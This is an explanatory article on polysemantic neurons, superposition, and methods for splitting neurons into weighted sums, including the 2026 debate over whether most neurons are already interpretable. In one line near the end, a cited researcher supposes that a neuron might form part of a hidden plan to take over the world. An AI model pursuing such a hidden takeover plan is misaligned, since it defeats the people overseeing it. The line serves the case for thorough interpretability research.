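# Splitting polysemantic neurons into linear combinations of neurons: methods and evidence

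## What does it mean to split a neuron into weighted sums of neurons?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs one number per input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, want to know what each number represents. Sometimes they can tell, as when one neuron fires at curves of a certain orientation and another at dog heads. Many other neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and neurons that respond to only one thing monosemantic.

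The standard example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. (In a convolutional network like this one, a "neuron" is a channel, one set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image.) In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that it fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property common to all of these. Cammarata has since argued that cat faces and car fronts share a V-shaped contour, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (October 2026). AISafety.info, an introductory site, suggests testing such proposals on other things that have the supposed shared property. If the neuron detected "sleekness", for example, snakes and ferrets should excite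 it too.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to label, and they also make the weights between neurons hard to interpret. Researchers use these weights to follow a computation, but a weight is only as clear as the two neurons it connects. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

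### Directions in place of neurons

One remedy is to use weighted sums of neurons, rather than single neurons, as the unit of analysis. The outputs of all the neurons in a layer for one input form a list of numbers called the activation vector. This vector is a point on a plane if the layer has two neurons, and a point in a 500-dimensional space if it has 500. A direction in that space is a list of weights, one per neuron. We measure how active a direction is by multiplying each neuron's output by its weight and adding up the results, which gives a weighted sum of neurons. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, so a search for directions can still find single neurons.

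Researchers hope that some directions respond to one thing where the neurons respond to several, and that each such direction corresponds to a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of "feature". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it includes cat-plus-car, which seems to be a mixture of two features, cat and car. "Any property that people can understand" is too narrow, because a network that predicts protein folding might rely on chemistry that no human has noticed yet. The paper tentatively adopts "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron", and acknowledges that this is slightly circular.

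Treating features as directions also assumes that they add, so an input with two features should produce the sum of their vectors, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) tested this on a small scale in an image network. The activation vector for a photograph of two pets resembled the sum of the vectors for each pet alone, and over ten further examples the resemblance was well above a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵). The same comparison on the raw pixels showed no significant effect (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples are too few to establish a general rule, but they make the assumption reasonable to work with.

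### Two ways to mix features

Take a layer with just two neurons, and suppose that the network represents two features in it. A cat face of strength 1 produces the outputs (0.6, 0.8). A car front of strength 1 produces (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, so anyone who inspects the neurons singly will report two polysemantic neurons. (The minus sign means that a car front lowers the second neuron. In a layer that cuts negative outputs to zero, the example applies to the values before the cut.)

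Now show the network a picture with a cat face of strength 3 and a car front of strength 1:

- Neuron 1 outputs 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.
- Neuron 2 outputs 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8.

You can't learn much about either feature from 2.6 or 1.8 alone. Weighting the two neurons by 0.6 and 0.8 gives 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3, the strength of the cat face. Weighting them by 0.8 and −0.6 gives 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 1, the strength of the car front. The recovery is exact for any pair of strengths. The two features are at right angles to each other but at an angle to the neurons, so rotating the axes and flipping one of them lines the axes up with the features.

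Two features can be separated even if their directions are not at right angles. Suppose that a cat face produces (1, 0) and a car front produces (0.6, 0.8). Using the cat face's own direction, (1, 0), as the weights gives 0.6 for a car front alone, when it should give 0. The weights (1, −0.75) correct this, because a car front then gives 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 and a cat face still gives 1. The weights that read out a feature can therefore differ from the direction that the feature adds to the activation vector. Suitable weights exist as long as no feature's direction is a linear combination of the others, which requires at least as many neurons as features.

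When a third feature is added but there are still only two neurons, the most even arrangement places the three directions 120 degrees apart: cat face at (1, 0), car front at (−0.5, 0.87), and dog head at (−0.5, −0.87). When a picture contains only a cat face, reading along the cat direction gives 1, but reading along the car or dog direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. Researchers call this spillover interference.

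No choice of weights can separate the three features. Their directions add up to zero, so both neurons output 0 for a picture with all three features at strength 1, just as they do for a picture with none. For the same reason, no other formula that uses only the two outputs can separate the features.

### Why sparsity becomes necessary

The three features can still be recovered if we know that at most one of them is ever present. The readings for a cat face are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing every negative number with zero gives the correct result of 1, 0, 0. Many networks contain this operation, called ReLU, and it works equally well for a car or a dog.

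The simple rule is less accurate when two features are present. A cat face and a car front, both at strength 1, produce (0.5, 0.87), and the three readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU picks out the right two features, but at half their strength. A more careful procedure gets the strengths right as well. Infinitely many combinations yield (0.5, 0.87), including cat 1 and car 1, or cat 2, car 2 and dog 1. Only the first of these leaves a feature at zero, as do none of the others, so someone who knows that pictures rarely contain all three will choose it. Mathematicians have long studied this kind of inference as compressed sensing, the recovery of a long list of numbers from a short one when most of the long list is zero. But if the picture did contain cat 2, car 2 and dog 1, the procedure would return the wrong answer, and the error could not be detected from the activations.

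Researchers call features sparse when each is absent from most inputs. Real features are plausibly sparse, since most positions in a photograph contain no dog head and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King. Wide layers also make sharing easier. A space with n dimensions fits only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with n, so each overlap in a wide layer can be much closer to zero than the −0.5 in the example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are good candidates for sharing, while features that are frequent or matter for safety may need directions with less overlap.

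### Superposition

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues used the word in 2020 to describe what they saw in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues took the mixing of a feature that already had a clean detector as a sign that mixing saves neurons.

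Elhage and colleagues turned the observation into a theory they could test in tiny networks. They trained each network to compress a list of made-up features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct the list. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When all five features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

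Sparsity alone isn't enough for superposition to reduce a network's loss. The network also needs a nonlinear step that can remove small errors. In a purely linear network with equally important features, leaving out a feature adds 1 to the simplified loss, and each feature adds the square of its overlap with every other feature. If three features are arranged in a triangle, as full-length directions 120 degrees apart, each pair overlaps by −0.5, and the six ordered pairs add 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. This is worse than dropping one feature, which adds only 1. Shortening the three directions can lower the triangle's loss to 1 but no further, so a linear network gains nothing from superposition. If the output has a ReLU and only one feature is active at a time, every −0.5 becomes 0. The triangle then has zero loss, while dropping a feature still adds some.

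They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature takes up. This is the squared length of the feature's vector, divided by the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors, including its own, onto its direction. Features at right angles to each other each have a value of 1. In the triangle, each feature has a value of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so the three features together take up the two available dimensions.

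Storing features in superposition is easier than computing with them. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons. Each neuron served a single feature when the features were always present, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature was present in only one in a thousand inputs. The network still computed a useful approximation in the second case. So superposition can produce polysemantic neurons in a layer that performs computation, though Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over to networks of ordinary size.

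### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is a property we observe in neurons, and one explanation for it is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. People often use the two words interchangeably.

Elhage and colleagues give a formal criterion for superposition. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. Then WᵀW contains the overlaps between every pair of features, and the representation is in superposition if WᵀW has no inverse. For the two features at right angles, WᵀW has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so it is invertible. For the triangle, it has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, so each row adds up to zero and it has no inverse.

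If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as both neurons in the first pair were. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and others showing that noise in the neurons, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can produce polysemantic neurons by accident, even when there is no shortage of dimensions. Superposition can also occur where it makes little sense to talk of neurons, such as in the word vectors that a language model starts with.

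If a layer's features merely lie at an angle to its neurons, they can be recovered exactly by finding the right weighted sums, and no more sums are needed than there are neurons. If the layer is in superposition, recovering the features takes more directions than neurons and a rule for deciding which few are active, and the result will usually be approximate. Which case holds in large language models remains an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still classes superposition there as a hypothesis.

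### What the sum runs over

"A weighted sum of neurons" has more than one meaning in the literature, and readers who miss this may compare methods that have different purposes.

So far, the weighted sum has combined the outputs of neurons in the same layer. It projects outputs the network has already computed onto a new axis. The network doesn't have to compute this sum anywhere, but it easily could, because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of this kind.

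Splitting a neuron can also mean dividing up its inputs. Every neuron in InceptionV1 is already a weighted sum of the neurons in the layer below, followed by a ReLU. One can sort its incoming connections into groups, such as those that carry evidence of cats and those that carry evidence of cars, and make each group into a new unit, called a subunit. The subunits' weighted sums add up to the original neuron's weighted sum, but after a ReLU is applied to each, their outputs may not add up to the neuron's output. For example, if the cat group contributes 2 and the car group −1 for some picture, the neuron outputs ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, while the subunits output 2 and 0, which add up to 2.

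In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splitting a neuron can also mean splitting its weights. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. A neuron in an MLP layer (the part of a transformer block that has neurons in the ordinary sense) has one list of weights for reading from the stream and another for writing to it. Each list is a direction in the residual stream, and one can try to split that direction into a sum of simpler ones without running the network on any input. This is not strictly a sum of neurons, because the coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons. To explain why, Elhage and colleagues imagine applying an arbitrary invertible transformation to such a vector and undoing it in the weights that read the vector. The network behaves exactly as before, but every coordinate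 now means something else. Neurons in an MLP layer do have a special status because the activation function acts on each one separately, so it makes sense to ask what one of them detects.

### One neuron or the whole layer

Splitting a single neuron, such as 4e:55, means finding a short list of parts, such as one for cat faces, one for cars, and perhaps one for cat legs. Decomposing a whole layer means finding a single set of directions such that every activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. The best-known tool for decomposing a layer is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct each activation vector using only a few of its many units.

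Decomposing the layer also splits each neuron in it. In the triangle, neuron 1 outputs cat − 0.5 × car − 0.5 × dog, and neuron 2 outputs 0.87 × car − 0.87 × dog. These formulas follow from the three directions and show what each neuron mixes and in what proportion.

Neuron 1 gives the same output, −0.5, for a car front and a dog head, so its outputs alone cannot separate the two, and neuron 2 is needed as well. A method for splitting single neurons must therefore get the missing information from other neurons, the inputs or the weights. Its advantage is that it stays close to a part the network certainly has, and it does not need to get thousands of other directions right first.

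### How one could tell that a direction is a feature

Any list of weights defines a direction. Mathematically, splitting a neuron into "cat" and "car" is no better than splitting it into "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", so a method that outputs a direction has not necessarily found a feature. Five kinds of test can help determine whether it has.

The oldest test is to ask whether people find the direction coherent. People see the inputs that activate it most and try to name what those inputs have in common or, better, predict which new inputs will activate it. Success would mean that the direction corresponds to a human concept. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to compare neurons with learned directions in psychophysical experiments, and *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*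 (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) also bases its measures of interpretability on behavioural tasks. The choice of inputs matters because, in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, many neurons had one main feature that accounted for nearly all their strongest activations, with other features mixed in at lower activations.

A researcher can also test a method on features they made up, so that the right answer is known. They mix the features as in the triangle, give the method only the mixed activations, and compare the directions it returns with the original ones. This can show that the method is able to find features, and under what conditions it fails. The result applies to a real network only to the extent that the made-up features resemble the network's own, for example in how sparse they are or how often they occur together.

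A method's directions should also be compared with random ones, because people see patterns easily, and the twenty images that most activate an arbitrary weighted sum of neurons may well look related. If the method's directions score no better than random ones under the same procedure, their coherence is not evidence for the method. If they score better, the method has found some structure, but it might be structure in the data that the network doesn't use.

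Many methods start from random numbers, so we can rerun them with different numbers and check whether they find the same directions. A direction that appears in only one of ten runs may result from the random start. If a direction appears in every run, it results from either the activations or a constant bias of the method, but we can't tell which by rerunning the method.

Finally, the network's behaviour should depend on the direction. Researchers remove it from the activations (ablation), or push the activations along it (steering), and check whether the output changes as expected from the proposed meaning. For curve detectors in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues not only examined what excites them but also read the curve-detecting algorithm off the incoming weights, checked that later neurons use the detectors' output to detect circles and spirals, and set the weights of a replacement by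 hand. This kind of evidence is the most direct test of whether the network uses a feature, but superposition complicates it. Deleting the cat direction in the triangle moves a car front on its own from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), which lowers the reading along the car direction from 1 to 0.75. Some of any resulting change in the network's output is therefore due to the weaker car reading.

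## How mixed are individual neurons?

Splitting neurons is worthwhile only if many of them are mixed. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about how many are mixed, partly because they have counted different things.

### Early evidence

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared single neurons in image classifiers with random directions in the same layer. For each neuron and each direction, they collected the held-out images that activated it most. The images seemed coherent in both cases, so they concluded that single neurons are no better to inspect than random combinations of neurons.

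This comparison relied on people's impressions of pictures. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues instead measured how well neurons matched concepts, using a collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and colours pixel by pixel. They compared the area where a neuron was strongly active with the area marked for each concept, and called the neuron a detector for that concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area. They then rotated the activations of a 256-neuron layer of AlexNet, another early image classifier, onto random axes. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A rotation loses no information, so the number should have stayed about the same if neurons were just like other directions.

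Neurons in that layer are therefore special compared with random directions, but the test doesn't show that they are unmixed. A neuron with an overlap of 4% could also respond to many other things. Each neuron also gets only its best-matching label, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would count as a detector of whichever matched better.

The first counts for language models allowed each neuron to have several meanings. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) sampled ten neurons from each of a model's 16 layers. Human experts looked for recurring patterns in the 25 pieces of text that activated each neuron most, and found about 3.6 patterns per neuron on average. This average can overstate the number of unrelated meanings, because a shared last word and a shared topic count as two patterns even when they go together.

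In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues started instead with over 100 features of text, such as being in French, and trained simple classifiers to detect each one from a model's neurons. They varied how many neurons each classifier could use to see how widely the model spread the information. They tested seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the early layers, many features, including compound words such as "social security", needed a combination of neurons that each also responded to many other things. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single feature, including one for French.

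By 2023 the evidence was mixed, and the most discouraging results came from attempts to label neurons in bulk. That year, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, and then checked how well each description predicted the neuron's activations. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, also from 2023, rated neurons in a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0.

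### A V shape in place of cats and cars

Both figures appear in Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, which disputes how researchers interpreted them. Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern networks are readable as they are, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and previously co-wrote *Zoom In*, the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and started the OpenAI labelling project.

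He now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it fires for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train too. Round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. This description is harder to apply to cat legs, which were also on the original list.

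Cammarata also withdraws the example used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature is spread over dog neurons. He helped find that circuit, but now says that no later neuron uses the combination and that he knows of no other published example.

Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. He reports that ordinary improvements to it, with the same training data and model size, make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network has several for different kinds of car, rather than neurons that respond to unrelated things.

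This last observation matters for any attempt to split neurons, because dividing a general car neuron into one part for vans and one for sports cars makes a category finer without separating a mixture.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata doesn't claim that every neuron responds to just one thing, but he explains most of the exceptions by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and can then extend to things related to those. In one example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Each step is small, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

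Under superposition, by contrast, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so the grouping tells us almost nothing about what they mean. If this explanation is right, researchers have to separate the features before they can study the network. If the grouping instead follows from how the neuron developed, they can study the neuron directly and treat it as having a few related meanings.

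How a neuron came to respond to several things is a separate question from what we can infer from its output. Even if the branches of the "iy" neuron developed for sensible reasons, we can't tell which of them made it active by looking at its activation alone.

Sometimes an apparent mixture has a common cause. Cammarata describes a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses encoded as seemingly random characters. Decoding the addresses gave words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led to "pr". This is good evidence of a common cause because the decoding could have produced words without "pr".

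### What the 90% counts

In the essay, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates come from preliminary audits.

A neuron pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output range. Poles are useful for many current language models because their neurons can produce strong outputs of both signs. Each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, the gate g and the up value u, and outputs SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ). This function is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. If g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, so the neuron outputs about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. If g is −3, the output is only about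 0.3 in size for either value of u. A positive output adds the neuron's outgoing weights to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts them, so the two signs can serve different purposes.

Labeling the two poles separately is reasonable because the sign distinguishes them, but it makes neurons look less mixed. A neuron with one meaning on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side counts as two clean poles, even though the neuron has two meanings. If 90% of poles had one meaning and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one meaning at each pole, and some of those would have different meanings at the two poles.

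The number also depends on how one decides what a job is. Cammarata is open about this, and notes several choices that change it:

- **How weak an activation still counts.** A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him.
- **What counts as one thing.** Two closely related idioms in different languages could be one meaning or two.
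- **How good the tool is.** An automated audit gave the Titanic neuron several unrelated jobs. In fact it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

In the sets he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are included, though he warns that the samples were small. This condition is looser than having one meaning, and the "iy" neuron would meet it.

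Press coverage often compared the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. The 2023 score also measured how well a description predicted activations, whereas the new one reflects a judgement about how many functions each pole has.

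Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. It reports that Cammarata has returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points in either direction, so the change of criterion is a much bigger source of uncertainty. Even so, both assessments are of the same model, so at least some of the pessimism of 2023 was probably due to the tools.

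### One broad meaning or several narrow ones

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

A loose standard would easily produce this result, because someone can find a description that covers almost any list of things. Cat faces and car fronts, for example, are both pointed and symmetrical, and both have two shiny round parts. The broader the description, the more of the neuron's activations it covers, and "visible objects" covers nearly all of them. Checking only the images that excite a neuron can't show that a description is too broad.

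What does count against it is an input that fits the description and leaves the neuron inactive. To test whether 4e:55 has one broad meaning or two narrow ones, we therefore need images on which the two accounts disagree:

| Image | If the neuron detects pointed shapes | If it detects cat faces and car fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face | Fires | Fires |
| Corner of a pool table | Fires | Does not fire |
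| Cat face with its ears flat and the outline round | Does not fire | Fires |
| Snail's shell | Does not fire | Does not fire |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish between the two accounts. The pool table and the bullet train belong in the second row, and the neuron fires for both, which supports Cammarata's account. Hindustan Times also reports that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, but we would expect that under either account. The third row needs cats and cars that are not pointed. This case may be less simple, because according to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. A neuron could well respond to both the shape and the objects, in which case its activation should be highest when they occur together.

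We can score a description of a neuron by counting the images for which it wrongly predicts whether the neuron fires. Suppose we show a neuron 20 cat faces, 20 car fronts and 60 other pointed things, and it fires for all the cats and cars but only 15 of the others. "Pointed things" is wrong about 45 images and "cat faces and car fronts" is wrong about only 15, so the narrow description is better. If the neuron had fired for 55 of the others, the broad description would be wrong about 5 images and the narrow one about 55. The result depends on testing near misses, which here are the other pointed things. Random photographs would be of little use because most contain no cat or car and nothing very pointed.

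Cammarata offers a partial reply to the charge of looseness. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". On his view, calling a neuron polysemantic means that nobody has a good explanation yet, and the cause may be a poor tool or a lack of imagination. The warning is fair, and the "pr" neuron supports it. But if we treat every failure to find one meaning as the observer's fault, no neuron could count as mixed. The claim needs a test, fixed in advance, that a description could fail.

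Nanda's other worry would remain even if most neurons passed such a test. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Others doubt that much has changed. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

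### The technical paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published the technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, so their results are not a direct check on the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B. In a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons of each layer form groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word).

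Tigges and colleagues study what each neuron does and largely set aside whether it has one meaning, since that depends on what counts as a single concept. They trace which earlier parts of the network drive the neuron and which later parts use its output, then group similar cases into "modes". They find that most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

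AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model that had only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a simulation test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired at best. New text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

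The simulation result is the most informative about breadth, because a description that is too broad would predict activations in the wrong places. The 95% figure is weaker evidence because random text is an easy comparison, as in the example with random photographs. The description "Colorado or tornadoes" would pass as easily as "Colorado". The third test shows that a description includes something that excites the neuron, but it doesn't rule out that other things excite it too.

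In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) argued that the choice of prompts affects how interpretable a model appears. People who want to understand these models often worry about unusual situations, where a neuron with one mode on ordinary text might have another.

### Strong activations and the router

Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong activations because they find that the model's predictions depend mostly on those. When they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations can mostly be ignored, so can many of the secondary meanings that appear only in them.

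In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tried this on 23 open models, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. The share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure also leaves out an expert that is always switched on, and when that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule.

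These numbers are consistent with the claim that single neurons are readable. But even if all of those 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, explaining one token would involve a great many of them at once.

Neurons in experts look unusually selective when measured only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens into groups. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the inputs first. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and still plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure itself.

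### Judging a neuron by its output

All the counts based on meaning, from Geva and colleagues to the audits of Qwen3-32B, start mainly from what makes a neuron fire. A neuron's effect when it fires can also be mixed or unmixed. Its outgoing weights are the same every time, so if they blend two unrelated concepts, the neuron adds both at once.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that about 1% or less of the cases they sampled were of this kind. This is consistent with *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, in which Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons. However, the 1% is a share of sampled cases rather than of neurons, and it doesn't measure how many unrelated inputs a neuron responds to.

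One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John". The neuron looks thoroughly polysemantic when judged only by these inputs, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't reveal the connection. Grouping its inputs by topic would split the neuron in two, even though it has the same effect on the output for both prompts.

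## Can a neuron be split by grouping the inputs that excite it?

A simple way to split a neuron is to group the inputs that excite it and look for a direction matching each group. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) groups images by their activation vectors and calls the resulting directions concept vectors. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) instead groups images by which units in the layer below made the neuron fire. Both are short workshop papers on image classifiers, and O'Mahony and colleagues describe theirs as a proof of concept.

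### From images to concept vectors

O'Mahony and colleagues worked with Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. They took 130 random images from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a layer near the end of the network, they averaged the outputs of each of the 2,048 channels over all positions to get one activation vector per image.

Their procedure for one neuron has four steps:

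1. Take the 100 images that most excite the neuron.
2. Measure the distance between the activation vectors of every pair of images, and cluster the images hierarchically. Each image starts as its own cluster. The algorithm keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters, and stops when the next merge would exceed a distance threshold.
3. Sort the images again into the same number of clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each image to the nearest of several centres and moves the centres until they settle. Discard the images that fit their cluster poorly, then discard any cluster with fewer than five images.
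4. Average the activation vectors in each remaining cluster and scale the average to length 1. This is the concept vector.

The clustering uses all 2,048 neurons, so it can separate two images for which the chosen neuron has exactly the same output.

Neuron 35 is the main example. With the threshold at 15, the 100 images that excite it most form three clusters: apples, sports scenes and a net-like pattern. Only three images are mainly net-like, so that cluster falls below the minimum size and is dropped. Removing outliers as well leaves 52 images to define the two concept vectors.

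The two vectors look like a clean split. O'Mahony and colleagues found that the images in their collection with the largest projection onto one vector showed apples, and those with the largest projection onto the other showed sports scenes. They also generated images to excite each direction. The apple vector produced round shapes with a dent for the stem, and the sports vector produced large green areas like a playing field. The same technique produced nothing recognisable for neuron 35 itself.

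Neuron 16 fires for many kinds of elliptical shapes, and its images form a single cluster. Neuron 1 fires for underwater scenes, which the method divides into two clusters, one of general scenes such as coral and one of scuba divers. These two clusters merge at a higher threshold.

### The threshold sets the number of concepts

The merge distances that O'Mahony and colleagues give for neurons 35 and 1 show how much depends on this setting:

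| Threshold | Clusters for neuron 35 | Clusters for neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 (apples, sports, nets) | 2 (general scenes, divers) |
| 20 | 2 (apples, sports) | 1 (underwater) |
| 30 | 1 | 1 |

The method gives no basis for choosing a threshold of 20 over 15 or 30. A threshold of 20 probably matches most people's intuition, since apples and sports seem unrelated while divers belong under water. The right range also changes from layer to layer, because distances grow with the size of the outputs.

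O'Mahony and colleagues regard the threshold as an advantage because it lets users choose how fine the concepts are. That is reasonable for exploring a network, but it makes the method a poor way to count meanings. They found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed in this layer, but that result depends on the threshold, which can be set to split every neuron or none. Two clusters may also be varieties of one meaning, such as vans and sports cars for a neuron that responds to cars in general.

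### What the human test supports

Eight people, three of them domain experts, answered ten questions about the concept vectors. To avoid picking favourable cases, O'Mahony and colleagues used concepts from the first eight neurons in the layer and drew images at random from those with the largest projections.

In four questions, participants had to find an intruder image that came from another concept vector with the same starting neuron, and everyone found it every time. In another four, they judged whether a given label fitted a set of images, and they agreed in 31 of 32 judgements (97%). The one dissenter, an expert, preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". In the last two questions, participants wrote labels in their own words.

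These results are good evidence that people see the same thing in those four sets of images. They are much weaker evidence about concept vectors in general, because all eight people looked at the same four sets. If 70% of all concept vectors had coherent images, four chosen at random would all have them about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

The intruder task may also have been easy, because the method had already pushed the clusters apart. A person can spot an apple among football pitches without a precise concept of "apple". O'Mahony and colleagues didn't give participants the same task with random directions or with the original neurons. This is a serious omission, because Szegedy and colleagues had reported ten years earlier that the top images for random directions also look coherent.

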